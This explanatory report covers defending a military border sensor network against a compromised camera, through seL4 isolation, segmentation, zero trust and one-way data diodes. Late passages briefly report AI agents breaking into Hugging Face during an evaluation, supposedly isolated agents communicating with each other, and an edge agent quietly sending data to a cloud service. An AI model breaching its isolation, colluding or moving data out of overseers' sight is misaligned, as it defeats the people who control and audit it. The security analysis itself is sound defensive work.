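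Of the attacks in HACMS, the second comes closest to a false report from camera 17, and it got through the partition. Klein and colleagues write that the worst an attacker in the camera partition could do is send incorrect data, and that the receiving software therefore has to check what it gets. The helicopter could compare its own position with a map, but a command system has no equally simple way to check a report that a distant road is empty.

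### How strong the evidence is

DARPA writes that the hackers were "mathematically guaranteed to remain stuck in that partition". The contractors' papers do not support this claim for the aircraft they tested. At the time, the complete set of proofs applied only to an older Arm version of seL4. The quadcopter used an Arm processor with support for virtual machines, for which the developers had proved functional correctness but not yet the security properties. The helicopter had an Intel processor, and Rockwell Collins reported in 2017 that the proof for 64-bit Intel chips still had gaps.

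The helicopter therefore passed a demanding test with a kernel very similar to one that had a full proof, but this is not a mathematical guarantee. The red team's conclusion, which Cofer and colleagues quote, was more careful than DARPA's. The team called the vehicles resilient against "most forms of attack" and reported no isolation failures in the formally verified components it assessed.

The proofs have since largely caught up. In August 2026 the Australian company Proofcraft (2026) completed the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm processors, which are common in small devices. Together with earlier proofs, this establishes isolation between programs on these chips, under the usual assumptions. The new proof also accounts for virtual processors, which the kernel needs to run Linux in a partition. Work to prove that the system starts with the right permissions had begun but was not finished.

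The HACMS red team tried to get from a camera to the flight controls of a single aircraft, but nobody tested whether an intruder could reach another aircraft or a headquarters. Isolation inside camera 17 would still help limit that kind of spread, because an adversary who cannot leave the classifier has a harder time reaching the network. But it cannot replace separating devices on the network, because if the enemy replaces all of a camera's software, only barriers outside that camera remain.

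### Newer work on drones

In *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks*, Amorim, Taylor and colleagues (2025) object that HACMS protected drones against malformed commands but not against harmful ones in the correct format. For example, someone who has taken over a ground station can order a drone to open its parachute while it is still climbing. The command is authenticated, and obeying it may wreck the drone.

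The design uses seL4 to put the drone's network software in one partition and its autopilot in another. Before a command reaches the autopilot, a monitor checks it against rules such as "open the parachute only if the drone is not gaining height". Without the partitions, an intruder in the network software could bypass the monitor and send commands straight to the autopilot.

The monitor detected all three kinds of attack that the researchers tried, but they had written its rules with those attacks in mind and ran every test in a simulator. The complete design needed about 46 megabytes more memory than ordinary Linux. The average message delay rose from 3.4 to 4.1 milliseconds with ArduPilot, a widely used autopilot, and from 1.0 to 6.9 milliseconds with PX4, another. The researchers attribute much of the delay to the way their partitions exchange data and expect that better engineering could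 reduce it. A delay of 7 milliseconds would hardly matter for a camera that sends one report per second.

DARPA has continued this work in a programme called PROVERS, which aims to give such tools to defence engineers who are not experts in formal methods. Collins Aerospace, the successor to Rockwell Collins, leads one of the teams. Cofer (2025), in *Integration of seL4 in a Flight Vehicle Mission System*, reports that the team ran the company's RapidEdge software in a virtual machine on seL4. RapidEdge lets several drones plan and fly a mission together. It needed no changes and completed a surveillance mission in a simulation that included the type of processor used in the real system.

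Cofer lists strong isolation among the benefits, but so far it mostly surrounds the software as a whole. The part that communicates with the sensors shares a virtual machine with the part that manages the mission, so an intruder who got in through a sensor might still reach the mission controls. Klein and colleagues, who include several of Cofer's former HACMS partners, warn that moving a system into a virtual machine adds no security until engineers split it into several partitions, as they did on the helicopter. The Collins team was considering such a split for later phases, along with a firewall and a monitor for suspicious behaviour.

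According to the seL4 summit abstracts (2026), the PROVERS team was using tools on RapidEdge that automatically generate such monitors from a model of the system. The abstracts also announce a demonstration of seL4 on the Throwbot 3, a small reconnaissance robot that soldiers and police throw into dangerous places. Its developers worry that an enemy could capture it and take it apart, which is also the main worry about camera 17.

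### Would a modern AI model fit?

A partition can hold an AI model of any size, as long as the device has enough memory. A small classifier with 10 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) takes about 10 megabytes at one byte per parameter, and a large vision model with 7 billion parameters takes about 3.5 gigabytes at half a byte per parameter. Nobody has to prove anything about the model, because the kernel treats everything in that partition as untrusted. This is a considerable advantage because nobody knows how to prove that a large neural network will recognise every truck.

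Computing power is more of a problem. The seL4 proofs do not cover a kernel that runs on several processor cores at once, and large models are slow on a single core. The Collins team reached this limit even with ordinary software, and had to run two applications on another computer because they did not fit on the one core available. Developers are working on an alternative that runs a separate copy of the kernel on each core.

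Most designers would instead run the model on an *AI accelerator*, a chip or part of a chip specialised for neural-network arithmetic. Accelerators usually read and write memory without going through the main processor, which is called *direct memory access* (DMA). But the proofs assume that devices with DMA are either absent or well behaved. An intruder who controlled the accelerator might be able to make it read the key from another partition or overwrite the kernel.

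Many processors have a component called an *IOMMU* that can prevent this by restricting each device to certain areas of memory. Designers could use it to confine the accelerator to the classifier's partition. But the HACMS contractors left it out of their proofs, and the seL4 developers were still working on a clean model of it in 2026. The alternative is to verify the driver, the software that operates the device. One company has done this for an Ethernet driver, but drivers for AI accelerators are usually much larger and often secret. A camera with an accelerator can therefore have useful isolation today, though part of that isolation would depend on hardware and settings that the proofs do not cover.

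A larger model may also need a less restricted channel out of its partition. The quadcopter's camera could send only box coordinates, so an intruder could do very little through that channel. A vision model that describes a scene in sentences needs a channel that carries text, and seL4 can control where that text goes but not what it contains.

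## How can the sensor network be divided so that one compromised agent cannot reach the rest?

Once the enemy has replaced all the software on camera 17, the danger to the rest of the network depends on which other machines accept the camera's traffic. On a *flat network*, they all do, because any machine can send a message to any other. Flat networks are convenient because a technician can plug in a new device and it works at once.

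Segmentation replaces this freedom with a list of permitted connections. It is a central part of *zero trust*, a security approach that verifies every request and doesn't trust a device based on its place in the network. A traditional firewall checks traffic from outside but mostly doesn't check traffic between machines inside. Under zero trust, camera 17 has to prove its identity to the gateway even though both belong to the same army, and after that it may only deliver reports.

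### Drawing the boundaries

Designers begin by listing every flow of data that the network needs. In the border network, the cameras' reports to the command system are obvious, but it is easier to overlook what the cameras need to receive, such as the correct time, software updates and perhaps orders to turn or zoom. If the designers forget one of these, something stops working when the rules take effect, and a technician in a hurry may fix it by permitting far more than the cameras need. The NSA's guidelines for the 152 activities in the Pentagon's zero-trust strategy also begin with a discovery phase.

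The designers then separate the traffic by purpose into three *planes*. The data plane carries the reports, the control plane carries messages that determine how the network behaves, such as which route the reports take, and the management plane lets administrators change settings and install software. If all three share one connection, an adversary with camera 17's login may need only one more password to change the gateway's settings. A separate management network for administrators allows the gateway to block every camera from viewing those settings.

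Next, the designers group devices into zones. The ten cameras of a sector and their gateway make a natural zone, because they do the same job and do not need to contact another sector. Within and between zones, the network blocks every connection that is not on the approved list, a policy known as *deny by default*. Listing forbidden connections instead would require the designers to foresee every harmful one. Under deny by default, camera 17 may send reports to one service on its gateway and make no other connections. Such a rule would have stopped the Akira ransomware group from using a webcam to encrypt a company's files, because a webcam does not need to open files on a server.

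Something the adversary does not control has to enforce these rules. A firewall on camera 17 is useless once the adversary has replaced the camera's software. On a wired network, the switch that connects the cameras can block traffic between them. This is harder with radio, because the adversary can use camera 17's transmitter to send signals straight to camera 18. Camera 18 then has to ignore any message that lacks cryptographic proof that it came from the gateway.

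Dividing the network works only if each device has its own identity and keys. If all forty cameras share one key, an enemy who extracts it from camera 17 can pose as any of them, and the defender has to replace it on all forty. With individual keys, the enemy can pose only as camera 17, and the defender can cancel that key alone. Zhan and colleagues cite a civilian breach in February 2026, in which compromised credentials allowed control of 7,000 robot vacuum cleaners made by the Chinese company DJI.

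### Counting what camera 17 can reach

The border network has 46 machines, counting the command system as one: forty cameras, four gateways, the fusion server and the command system. On a flat network, camera 17 can address the other 45. With a zone for each sector, it can address ten machines, the nine other cameras in its sector and their gateway. If the designers also block traffic between cameras, it can address only the gateway.

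| Design | Machines camera 17 can address | Permitted pairs of machines in the whole network |
|---|---|---|
| Flat network | 45 | 1,035 |
| One zone per sector | 10 | 225 |
| One zone per sector, no traffic between cameras | 1 | 45 |

The last column counts the pairs of machines that may communicate. A flat network of *n* machines has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 such pairs, or 1,035 for 46 machines. Each sector zone has 11 machines and therefore 55 pairs, or 220 across the four sectors. The four connections from the gateways to the fusion server and the one from the fusion server to the command system bring the total to 225. Blocking traffic between cameras leaves 45 pairs, made up of the 40 connections from cameras to gateways and the same five beyond the gateways.

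Defenders can also watch 45 connections much more closely than 1,035. A message from camera 17 to camera 18, which would be normal on a flat network, becomes a reason to raise the alarm.

### Why reach is not the same as risk

The count covers only direct connections. An adversary who uses camera 17 to take over the gateway can address the fusion server, and from there the command system. The adversary can therefore still reach all 45 machines in several steps, though each step has to succeed.

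Suppose, for illustration, that the adversary has a 20 per cent chance of taking over any machine it can address. On the flat network it can attack the command system directly, with a 20 per cent chance of success. On the segmented network it has to take over the gateway, the fusion server and the command system in turn, and the chance falls to 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 per cent. But this assumes that the three attempts are independent. If the gateway and the fusion server use the same software to read reports, a flaw that works on one will probably work on the other. If it always does, the chance rises to 0.2 × 1 × 0.2, or 4 per cent.

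Identical software matters even more among the cameras, which an army would normally buy from one manufacturer and keep on the same version. Suppose the enemy has a 10 per cent chance of breaking into any given camera over a flat network. If every camera ran different software with independent flaws, the enemy could expect to take over about four of the other 39 and would almost never get them all. If they all ran the same software, the enemy would have a 90 per cent chance of getting none and a 10 per cent chance of getting all 39. The average loss is the same in both cases, but a command system can cope with false data from four cameras far better than from 39.

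Buying half the cameras from a second manufacturer would reduce the risk of losing them all to the same flaw, but the army would have to test and update two products. Segmentation leaves the shared flaw in place but limits how many other cameras an adversary can exploit from a compromised one. The adversary could reach 39 on the flat network, nine in a sector zone, and none directly if the cameras cannot contact each other.

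The gateway then becomes the main target, because it accepts messages from ten cameras left unguarded in the open and has a connection inwards. An adversary who controls it can also reach the other nine cameras in the sector, even if traffic between cameras is banned. The designers should therefore give the gateway as little software as possible, avoid sharing code between it and the fusion server, and send its logs to another machine where an intruder cannot delete them. They can also put a one-way link behind it. These measures are expensive, but protecting four gateways well is more realistic than protecting forty cameras.

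### The Pentagon's guidance

The US military now requires much of this for its operational technology, meaning programmable equipment that monitors or changes the physical world, such as the controls of a power grid or waterworks. The requirements are in *Zero Trust for Operational Technology*, which the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) published in November 2025. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon posts guidance on implementing zero trust for operational technology* counts 105 activities, 84 for the minimum "target level" and 21 for an advanced level.

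The Department of War states that the target level as a whole, which includes all the steps described above, is meant to prevent lateral movement. Each part of the armed forces has to map its information flows, separate the planes, and divide its bases into logical zones that limit movement between missions and distant units, then apply microsegmentation to individual devices and services. It must also block unauthorised devices by default, even if they connect through a serial cable or a local console, and issue a digital certificate to every device that can use one.

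Some exceptions matter for field sensors. Devices too simple for certificates may stay in service if the owner documents the risk. Units must also have "break-glass" mechanisms, which let equipment fall back on insecure protocols when a critical mission requires it. This is sensible because a commander may prefer an insecure report to none, but the battlefield is also where an enemy is most likely to exploit the fallback. The department asks for safeguards against misuse but leaves their design to the owners.

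Owners must also be able to disconnect parts of the network during an incident and keep them disconnected until it is over. With fine segmentation, they lose far fewer sensors when they do this. If they can isolate camera 17 by itself, they lose one camera instead of all ten in its sector.

The guidance has two serious limits for a network like the one on the border. The department warns that its controls "may be insufficient to prevent compromise" once an adversary has physical access. It refers owners to physical security measures such as fences, locked storage, patrols and surveillance cameras, which suit a pumping station better than a sensor that a robot has dropped in a contested forest.

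The other limit is that the guidance applies to a weapon's electricity supply but not to its internal targeting or firing systems. Camera 17 would probably count as operational technology because the definition includes systems that monitor the physical environment, but a similar camera built into an air-defence gun probably would not.

The department promised separate guidance for weapon systems but does not appear to have published any by early December 2026. DefenseScoop (2025) reported that officials expected to release a new zero-trust strategy covering more than ordinary IT around March 2026. The Department of War's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, also spoke of fortifying "interconnected weapon systems" when the Pentagon and CISA issued a joint guide for operational technology in 2026. *Pentagon turns cybersecurity focus to weapons systems, operational technology* (Bernstein,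 2026) reported on 3 December that defence leaders were still working to secure old hardware. The department may have circulated rules privately, but outsiders cannot judge how they apply to sensors.

The deadlines are also some way off. Ordinary IT systems must reach the target level by the end of fiscal 2027 (30 September). The guidance for operational technology gives no date. Resnick (2025), an adviser in the Pentagon's zero-trust office, showed slides with provisional dates of fiscal 2030 for the target level and 2033 for the advanced level.

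### Does segmentation hold in practice?

CISA's red teams have had mixed results when testing real networks. In an assessment published in July 2024, the team broke into one part of a federal agency's network through a web server that lacked a security update. It could not reach the Windows part from there because it had no logins for it. But the team also got into the Windows part directly by sending phishing emails to staff. There it found poorly protected administrator passwords, took over the whole Windows environment, and used a trusted connection to enter another organisation's network.

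Another assessment, published in November 2024, covered an operator of critical infrastructure. The team got into a server in the outer zone, which holds machines that face the internet. An inadequate firewall between this zone and the internal network let the team move inwards and take over several sensitive business systems. Both organisations had divided their networks. The division held in one place where the two sides used separate logins, but failed where the rules between zones were too loose or one administrator's password gave access to too much. Neither network was a military sensor network, but the same mistakes are easy to make on one.

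The US Army found a similar weakness at the centre of a new command network. In September 2025 its chief technology officer wrote an internal memo about an early prototype of Next Generation Command and Control, which the defence company Anduril was building with several partners. According to press reports in October, the memo rated the security risk as very high, partly because any authorised user could reach all the applications and data regardless of clearance or need. The Army replied that the review had helped it find and reduce the problems, and Anduril called the memo an outdated snapshot. Even if both are right, the memo shows why segmentation cannot stop at the gateway: if the command system has no internal divisions, an adversary who gets one ordinary account there can reach everything.

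The most recent military breach is harder to interpret. On 27 November 2026, Reuters reported that hackers had broken into Cloud One, the US Air Force's main cloud platform. The platform hosts scores of applications, according to the report carried by The Straits Times, *Hackers breach US Air Force flagship Cloud One computing platform* (2026). One of them, Cloud-Based Command and Control, combines data from air-defence radars and other sources across North America. It is a real counterpart to the fusion server in the border network.

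One anonymous source said the hackers had exploited a software flaw to reach the *control plane*, the layer that manages a cloud's applications and machines. The source compared it to a universal remote control. Reuters could not establish who the hackers were, how far they got or whether they took any data. No public evidence shows that they entered the air-defence application or that segmentation failed. Bernstein (2026), in *US Air Force cloud breach underscores risks ahead of 2027 zero trust*, reports that experts think the breach shows zero trust is a moving target rather than an end state.

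If the source is right, the breach points to a machine missing from the count of 46: the computer from which administrators manage the network. If this computer can change the settings of every camera, gateway and switch, an adversary who controls it can reach all 46 machines and rewrite the rules that separate them. The designers have to protect it at least as well as the command system. The breach also left Air Force staff unable to update applications on the platform, according to The Straits Times, just as companies across the technology industry were disclosing serious new flaws. Isolating part of a network often causes the same problem.

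A network can be closed to outsiders and still have no barriers inside, as tests on an edge-agent testbed show. Zhan and colleagues connected three AI agents through a *broker*, a program that receives messages and passes them to the machines that have subscribed to them. The broker was available only on a private network, but it accepted all four kinds of improper message that the researchers sent: one with no sender, one with a false sender, a copy of an earlier message, and one sent directly to a safety-critical channel. When the agents behaved correctly, all 100 commands that the researchers examined carried complete records of their origin, but those records could not be relied on if an agent gave false information.

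This was only a home network, and its broker ran without signatures or per-channel permissions, which a military designer would be expected to add. But the same weakness could get around the border network's rules. If each gateway runs a broker that lets any camera publish on any channel, camera 17 can send messages to camera 18 through the gateway, even though the network blocks direct traffic between them. The designers therefore have to restrict what each camera may publish and read on the broker, as well as which machines it may contact.

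In another incident on the testbed, an attacker sent obviously forged messages, and the agent that received them stopped trusting the whole channel, including its operator's genuine commands. The researchers had to restore its trust through a separate messaging service. An enemy who cannot break out of camera 17 might use the same trick to make the defenders cut off healthy cameras.

In the other test, the researchers gave an agent running on a phone 109 kilobytes of sensor data, which was more than its local model could handle. The software sent the data to a commercial cloud service without alerting anyone, and the transfer showed up only in a recording of the network traffic. Designers who map data flows during normal operation would miss a connection like this, but a deny-by-default rule would block it.

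During a security evaluation in July 2026, AI agents developed by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, which evaluates AI models, later found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated with each other. Lieutenant General Paul Stanton, head of the Pentagon's Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), called the break-in "eye-opening". But he thinks the defences are the same whether or not anyone intended the intrusion, according to *DISA boss highlights need for training, standardization to prepare for new era* (Harper, 2026).

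Stanton is more worried about whether soldiers can operate a zero-trust network. He told a conference in November 2026 that configuring the firewalls and microsegmentation was "non-trivial", and that expecting a command to manage it in a fight without proper training was a dream. He wants AI agents to change configurations automatically because people will be too slow against an adversary who uses AI. But the guidance for operational technology requires a person to approve changes to microsegmentation rules. Both positions are reasonable, since an incorrect rule can cut off a sector's sensors as effectively as an attack, but waiting for approval can give the adversary time to move on.

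### Sensors that need to talk to each other

Blocking traffic between cameras is easy only if each camera can reach its gateway directly. Many military radios form a *mesh*, in which each radio passes on its neighbours' messages. If a hill blocks a camera's signal to its gateway, other radios can relay its messages, and the network keeps working if the enemy destroys one radio. But neighbouring cameras in a mesh must be able to send messages to each other, so the network cannot block all traffic between them.

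But camera 17 can encrypt its report for the gateway, and camera 18's radio can pass it on without reading it or handing it to the computer that runs the classifier. The cameras then share a radio network but cannot use each other's services. An adversary on camera 17 could drop or delay the messages that pass through it, but could not read or forge them. The remaining danger is in the radios, because each one has to process its neighbours' messages about available routes. A flaw in the software that processes these messages could let an adversary spread from radio to radio, so designers should keep the radio separate from the classifier and the keys.

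Cooperating machines are harder to isolate because they need to read each other's messages. Drones in a swarm exchange positions to avoid collisions. The border cameras might similarly exchange alerts, with camera 17 alerting camera 18 to an approaching truck. If the forty cameras stand in a line and each may send alerts to the one on either side, camera 17 can address only its gateway, camera 16 and camera 18.

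Each camera can address the next one in line, as camera 18 can address camera 19. If these connections also cross between sectors, so that camera 20 can warn camera 21, one flaw in the software that reads the warnings could let an adversary spread to all forty cameras. Removing the three connections between sectors would limit the spread to ten cameras. The fusion server could pass on those warnings instead, but this would take longer and would fail if the enemy jammed the link to the server.

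Designers can reduce the risk further by restricting warnings to a few numbers, such as a position, a direction and a speed, which leaves little room for malformed data. They also have to decide how the cameras recognise each other. A single key for the whole group is simple and fast, but an enemy who extracts it from one camera can pose as any of the others. Individual signatures avoid this but lengthen each message. A common type takes 64 bytes, which would add about 13 per cent to a 500-byte report but more than double the length of a very short warning.

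Stanton describes a similar trade-off for larger units. A corps commander may accept the risk of sharing data freely within the corps's own area, but data leaving that area for the wider SIPRNet, the military's network for information classified as secret, has to pass through a security device. On the border, the commander of the second sector could let its ten cameras cooperate, knowing that the capture of one might mean losing all ten. Whether the attack then reached the other thirty would depend on what the gateway and the fusion server accept from that sector.

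## What does a one-way hardware link stop, and what does it let through?

Even a strictly segmented network has to leave a connection open for reports from each gateway to the fusion server. An adversary who has taken over the second sector's gateway can attack the server over that connection. A one-way link there still lets the reports reach the server but blocks the server's responses to the gateway.

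### How the hardware works

Two machines that communicate by light are usually connected by two optical fibres, one for each direction. *An Implementation of an Optical Data Diode* (Stevens, 1999) describes a one-way link built at Australia's defence research organisation, mainly by leaving out one fibre. Because the parts were ordinary commercial ones, the sending unit worked only while its detector received light, so Stevens added a third unit on the sending side to shine light into that detector. An inspector can confirm that the link is one-way by looking at where the fibres go.

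Manufacturers have since removed the unneeded parts. Arbit's *Data Diode* (2026) describes a receiver that plugs into a standard network port and contains no transmitter. The Dutch company Fox Crypto makes a separate box, in which a photocell turns incoming light into an electrical signal and a light source turns that signal back into light for the receiving network. Van Dorsselaer and Wesselingh explain in *Fort Fox Hardware Data Diode Security Target* (2023) that the outgoing port cannot turn light into an electrical signal, and that the box has no software or memory that anyone could alter.

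A firewall can also enforce a one-way rule, but the rule is a software setting, and the cables can still carry data both ways. Even a correct rule that lets only the gateway start connections has to let the fusion server's replies through, or the connections fail. Stevens pointed to the long public lists of firewall bugs and doubted that anyone could ever vouch for a firewall as strongly as for a diode.

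Some products sold as diodes are closer to firewalls. Airbus (2025) advertises a "software data diode" that returns status codes such as "success" or "error" to the sender. These codes help staff find faults, but an adversary on the gateway could also use them to learn which messages the device accepts.

### Computers that stand in for the other side

Most network software cannot work over a link without replies. TCP, the protocol that carries most web traffic and email, begins with a handshake between the two machines. The receiver then acknowledges what arrives, and the sender repeats whatever the receiver does not acknowledge. Engineers therefore put a *proxy* on each side of the diode, a computer that plays the part of the distant machine. In the border network, a report would cross in four steps:

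1. The gateway opens an ordinary two-way session with the sending proxy, which accepts the report and acknowledges it as the fusion server would have done.
2. The sending proxy extracts the report from the session, cuts it into numbered packets and sends them using UDP, a simpler protocol that needs no acknowledgement.
3. The diode carries the packets across as light.
4. The receiving proxy puts the report back together, opens a new session with the fusion server and delivers it.

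BAE Systems' *Cross Domain Solutions* describes the same conversion into numbered UDP packets and back. A *protocol break* ends one connection and passes on only its data in a new one. The gateway and the fusion server therefore never share a session. An attack that depends on irregularities in the session stops at the sending proxy, but the contents of the report still reach the fusion server.

The gateway's acknowledgement now means only that the sending proxy has the report. If the receiving proxy has lost power, the gateway will still get acknowledgements for reports that never arrive.

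### The cost of having no acknowledgements

A normal 500-byte report fits in one packet, but a report with a small photograph might need 20. If the link loses one packet in a thousand and the losses are independent, the chance that all 20 arrive is 0.999<sup>20</sup>, or about 98.0 per cent. A camera that sent such a report every second would lose about 71 an hour.

The simplest remedy is to send every packet twice, which doubles the traffic. Both copies of a packet are then lost only once in a million times, and the chance of a complete report rises to 0.999999<sup>20</sup>, or about 99.998 per cent. The same camera would lose about one report every 14 hours. In an early patent, *Method for transferring data from an unsecured computer to a secured computer*, Curt Nilsen of Sandia National Laboratories in the United States uses this approach and adds an alarm that goes off if both copies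 contain errors.

But losses on a diode often come in bursts, so if one copy of a packet is lost, a second sent straight after it is likely to be lost too. The fibre rarely loses anything. According to the engineering notes *packetloss explained*, most losses happen in the receiving computer, when its software does not empty the incoming queue fast enough. Once the queue is full, the computer discards every packet that arrives until there is room again.

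*Forward error correction* adds less traffic than sending everything twice. The sender calculates a few repair packets from the originals, and the receiver can rebuild the report from any large enough subset of the packets. With an ideal code, a report of 20 packets sent with four repair packets can be rebuilt from any 20 of the 24. ANSSI, France's cyber security agency, offers a free program for one-way links, *lidi* (2020), that uses a code of this type.

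Repair packets alone do not help against a burst longer than four packets. The sender also has to mix packets from many reports, so that a burst takes a few from each report instead of all from one. The table compares these methods for an average loss of one packet in a thousand. In the last column, the losses come in bursts of 100 packets, with an average of one burst in every 100,000 packets.

| Method | Traffic | Incomplete reports per 100,000, independent losses | Incomplete reports per 100,000, bursts of 100 |
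|---|---|---|---|
| Send once | 1× | 1,981 | 119 |
| Send the whole report twice, back to back | 2× | 2 | 99 |
| Send it twice, a second apart | 2× | 2 | Fewer than 1 |
| Add four repair packets | 1.2× | Fewer than 1 | 115 |
| Add four repair packets and mix 25 reports | 1.2× | Fewer than 1 | Fewer than 3 |

Bursts damage fewer reports than the same number of scattered packet losses, because the lost packets are concentrated in fewer reports. Sending everything twice in immediate succession almost eliminates scattered losses, but only reduces the number of reports damaged by bursts from 119 to 99. Waiting a second before sending the second copy or mixing reports works far better against bursts, though both add delay.

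Preventing the losses is better still. Stevens recommended a faster receiving computer with larger buffers or, failing that, a slower sender. Stevens's colleagues had shown that a well-configured receiver could take data at 98 per cent of a 10-megabit link's capacity without losing any. The short reports from the forty border cameras need only a tiny part of that capacity, so overload should be rare unless someone floods the link on purpose.

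Owl Cyber Defense's *How Data Diodes Secure Critical Government Networks* claims that the company's diodes lose no data within their specified bandwidth, which may well be true while everything is working. The manual for Cogent DataHub, a program that moves industrial data, warns that nobody can guarantee zero loss under all conditions, because a sender cannot tell that the receiver has failed. BAE Systems offers a backup that takes over in less than six seconds, but in that time up to 240 reports could be lost from forty cameras that each send one report per second.

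The receiving proxy can at least detect a gap in the numbering. In Stevens's prototype, a program listed the missing items and a person passed the list to the sending side by non-electronic means, since an electronic message would have created a return path. This is hardly worth doing for a camera that reports every second, because a newer report soon replaces the lost one. A camera that sends an alert only when a truck appears should send it several times in case some copies are lost.

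### Which side does the link protect?

Data diodes were developed because governments wanted to bring outside information into classified networks without letting classified information out. The computer scientist Fred Cohen published a design for "digital diodes" in 1988. Starlight, an Australian system invented principally by Mark Anderson, followed in 1992, and DST Group, the Australian government's defence research agency, licensed it to industry in 1996.

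In the 1990s, scientists at the US Naval Research Laboratory tried a compromise between one-way and two-way links, the *data pump*, which has a large channel into the secret network and a small one out for acknowledgements. The acknowledgements make delivery more reliable but require a return path. Malicious software on the secret side could leak information through that path by delaying some acknowledgements and not others, encoding the information in the pattern of delays.

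Owl's technology began with arms control. Sandia National Laboratories' *One-way network link keeps systems secure* says that Nilsen wanted to give people on classified computers access to unclassified monitoring data. Nilsen called the optical link completely one-way "unless your photodetector turns itself into a light bulb". Owl, then called Owl Computing Technologies, first obtained rights to the device in 1998.

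In all these cases the link points into the protected network and keeps secrets from leaving. The same hardware can also point outward. For example, a power station might send readings to an office through a diode so that neither the office staff nor anyone who has broken into the office can send a command to the turbines. Van Dorsselaer and Wesselingh treat these as separate uses of their product. The buyer relies on the diode only for confidentiality when the protected network receives data, and only for integrity when it sends data, meaning that nobody on the other side can alter anything in the protected network.

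The border network needs the one-way link to point inward, from the gateways to the command system. An adversary on a gateway then cannot read patrol plans through it. But the link protects the integrity of only the gateways and cameras, by blocking data from the command system.

### Secrecy and integrity pull in opposite directions

Two models from the 1970s explain why no choice of direction can solve this. Bell and LaPadula (1973), in *Secure Computer Systems*, laid the groundwork for a mathematical model of secrecy at MITRE, a non-profit research organisation that worked for the US Air Force. Every program and every file has a secrecy level. If S(p) is the level of a program and S(f) the level of a file, there are two rules:

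- The program may read the file only if S(f) ≤ S(p).
- The program may change the file only if S(p) ≤ S(f).

The first rule is obvious, since an unclassified program should not read secret files. *Secure Computer Systems* (Bell, 1974) justifies the second by arguing that a program that can read a secret file and write to an unclassified one might copy the secret into the unclassified file. That file's label would then be wrong, and the system would have lost control of the information. Under both rules, information can only move up to higher levels of secrecy. Bell allowed exceptions for programs that someone had shown to be trustworthy.

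Kenneth Biba, also at MITRE, applied the same method to sabotage in *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977). Here the level I measures how much harm an improper change could do, and how far a program can be trusted not to make one. Biba's "strict integrity" policy turns both inequalities round:

- The program may read the file only if I(p) ≤ I(f).
- The program may change the file only if I(f) ≤ I(p).

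Under this policy, information can only move from more trustworthy sources to less trustworthy ones. The policy bans reading less trustworthy data because Biba was worried about indirect attacks as well as direct ones, and listed "the supplying of false data" among the ways to subvert a system. Biba compared a direct attack to an assault with a knife and an indirect one to poison in someone's food.

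A camera in a forest has low secrecy and low integrity, and the command system has high levels of both.

| | Camera to command system | Command system to camera |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy model (Bell–LaPadula) | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Strict integrity model (Biba) | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Diode pointing into the command system | Carried | Blocked |

The inward diode fully enforces the secrecy model by blocking any flow from the command system back to the sensor. But it also lets sensor data into the command system, which the strict integrity model forbids because the sensor is less trusted. Applying both models here would block all traffic, as Ray (2018) points out in lecture notes on systems that use a single label for secrecy and integrity.

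Biba also described two less drastic policies. Under the "low-water mark" policy, a program may read anything, but its own integrity level falls to that of the least trustworthy thing it has read. Once the fusion server read a report from camera 17, its picture of the border would count as no more trustworthy than that camera. This describes the danger fairly, but the server would fall to the level of the worst camera within a second of starting up. Biba found the policy's behaviour "rather disagreeable" for similar reasons.

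The other policy, "ring", lets a program read less trustworthy data but makes it responsible for checking that data. The less trustworthy side still may not directly change anything on the more trustworthy side. An inward diode followed by content checks comes closest to this policy. But the diode cannot enforce the ban on direct changes, because it passes a packet that exploits a flaw in the receiving software just as it passes a genuine report.

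### Does it remove the risk of a pivot?

Owl promises in its essay that edge devices can report "without the risk of an adversary pivoting from a compromised sensor" to the command system. Suppose the enemy controls camera 17 and its gateway, and the fusion server is behind a correctly installed diode.

A one-way link stops the enemy from opening a session with the fusion server. A stolen password is useless over this link because the server cannot send a login prompt or confirm the password. Scanning also fails because no machine can send a reply, so the malware on the captured Ukrainian tablets would have found no machines through a diode.

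An enemy cannot steal data over the link, even with software on both sides, if three conditions given by Van Dorsselaer and Wesselingh are met. The diode, or several diodes pointing the same way, must be the only connection between the two networks. It must be guarded as carefully as the more sensitive side requires. Nobody on the receiving side may control its power supply, since switching it on and off could send a signal back. The first condition is the hardest to meet, because a command system normally has some way to send orders and updates to its sensors.

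A diode does not block malformed data. The diode itself has no software to attack, but the receiving proxy does, and the proxy must process whatever arrives. Stevens warned that a link pointing into a network exposes that network to hostile code that could destroy or manipulate data or overload the system. If such code takes over the proxy, the enemy has pivoted from the sensor into the receiving network and could send the code further instructions hidden in later reports.

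The enemy cannot see the results of their attempts, but the diode does not limit how many they can make. If each attempt had a one in a thousand chance of success, and the attempts were independent, a thousand attempts would have a 63 per cent chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent. Many failures would also crash the proxy or produce odd traffic, so the defenders would have a good chance of noticing, provided that somebody investigates crashes. GCSB's *Diodes* (2025), part of New Zealand's government security manual, advises agencies to monitor how much data crosses a diode, because a sudden change may indicate an attack.

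False reports and instructions aimed at the planning assistant get through even if the receiving proxy has no flaws, because the proxy repackages and delivers them with their content unchanged.

So Owl's claim is too strong. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2019) says in its guidance on cross-domain solutions that securing such a boundary takes more than "implementing a data diode with no additional security enforcement". It lists harmful content that damages the high side separately from harmful software that leaks data over a return path, and a diode addresses only the leak.

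There is still a good case for Owl's proposal. A diode rules out the two-way sessions used in the known attacks with more certainty than any firewall can. Independent evaluators can examine a box with no software much more thoroughly than a firewall, and Fox Crypto submitted its diode for the highest level of the Common Criteria, an international scheme for testing security products. The data checks Owl proposes alongside the diode also help. If the receiving proxy accepts only 500-byte reports with fixed fields, the software that reads them can be small enough to test exhaustively, and a blind attack on it would be very difficult.

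GCSB more defensibly claims that a diode makes it "much more difficult" to use the same path both to launch an attack and to get information out. Owl's claim would be hard to dispute if it said only that a diode greatly reduces the risk of a pivot.

### What "quantum immune" can mean

Owl calls the one-way flows "quantum immune" without explaining the term. It probably refers to code-breaking. A large quantum computer could break several widely used types of public-key cryptography, including common digital signatures, by solving the mathematical problems they depend on. A diode doesn't rely on such problems. It blocks return traffic because the receiving side has no light source pointing back, which computing power can't change.

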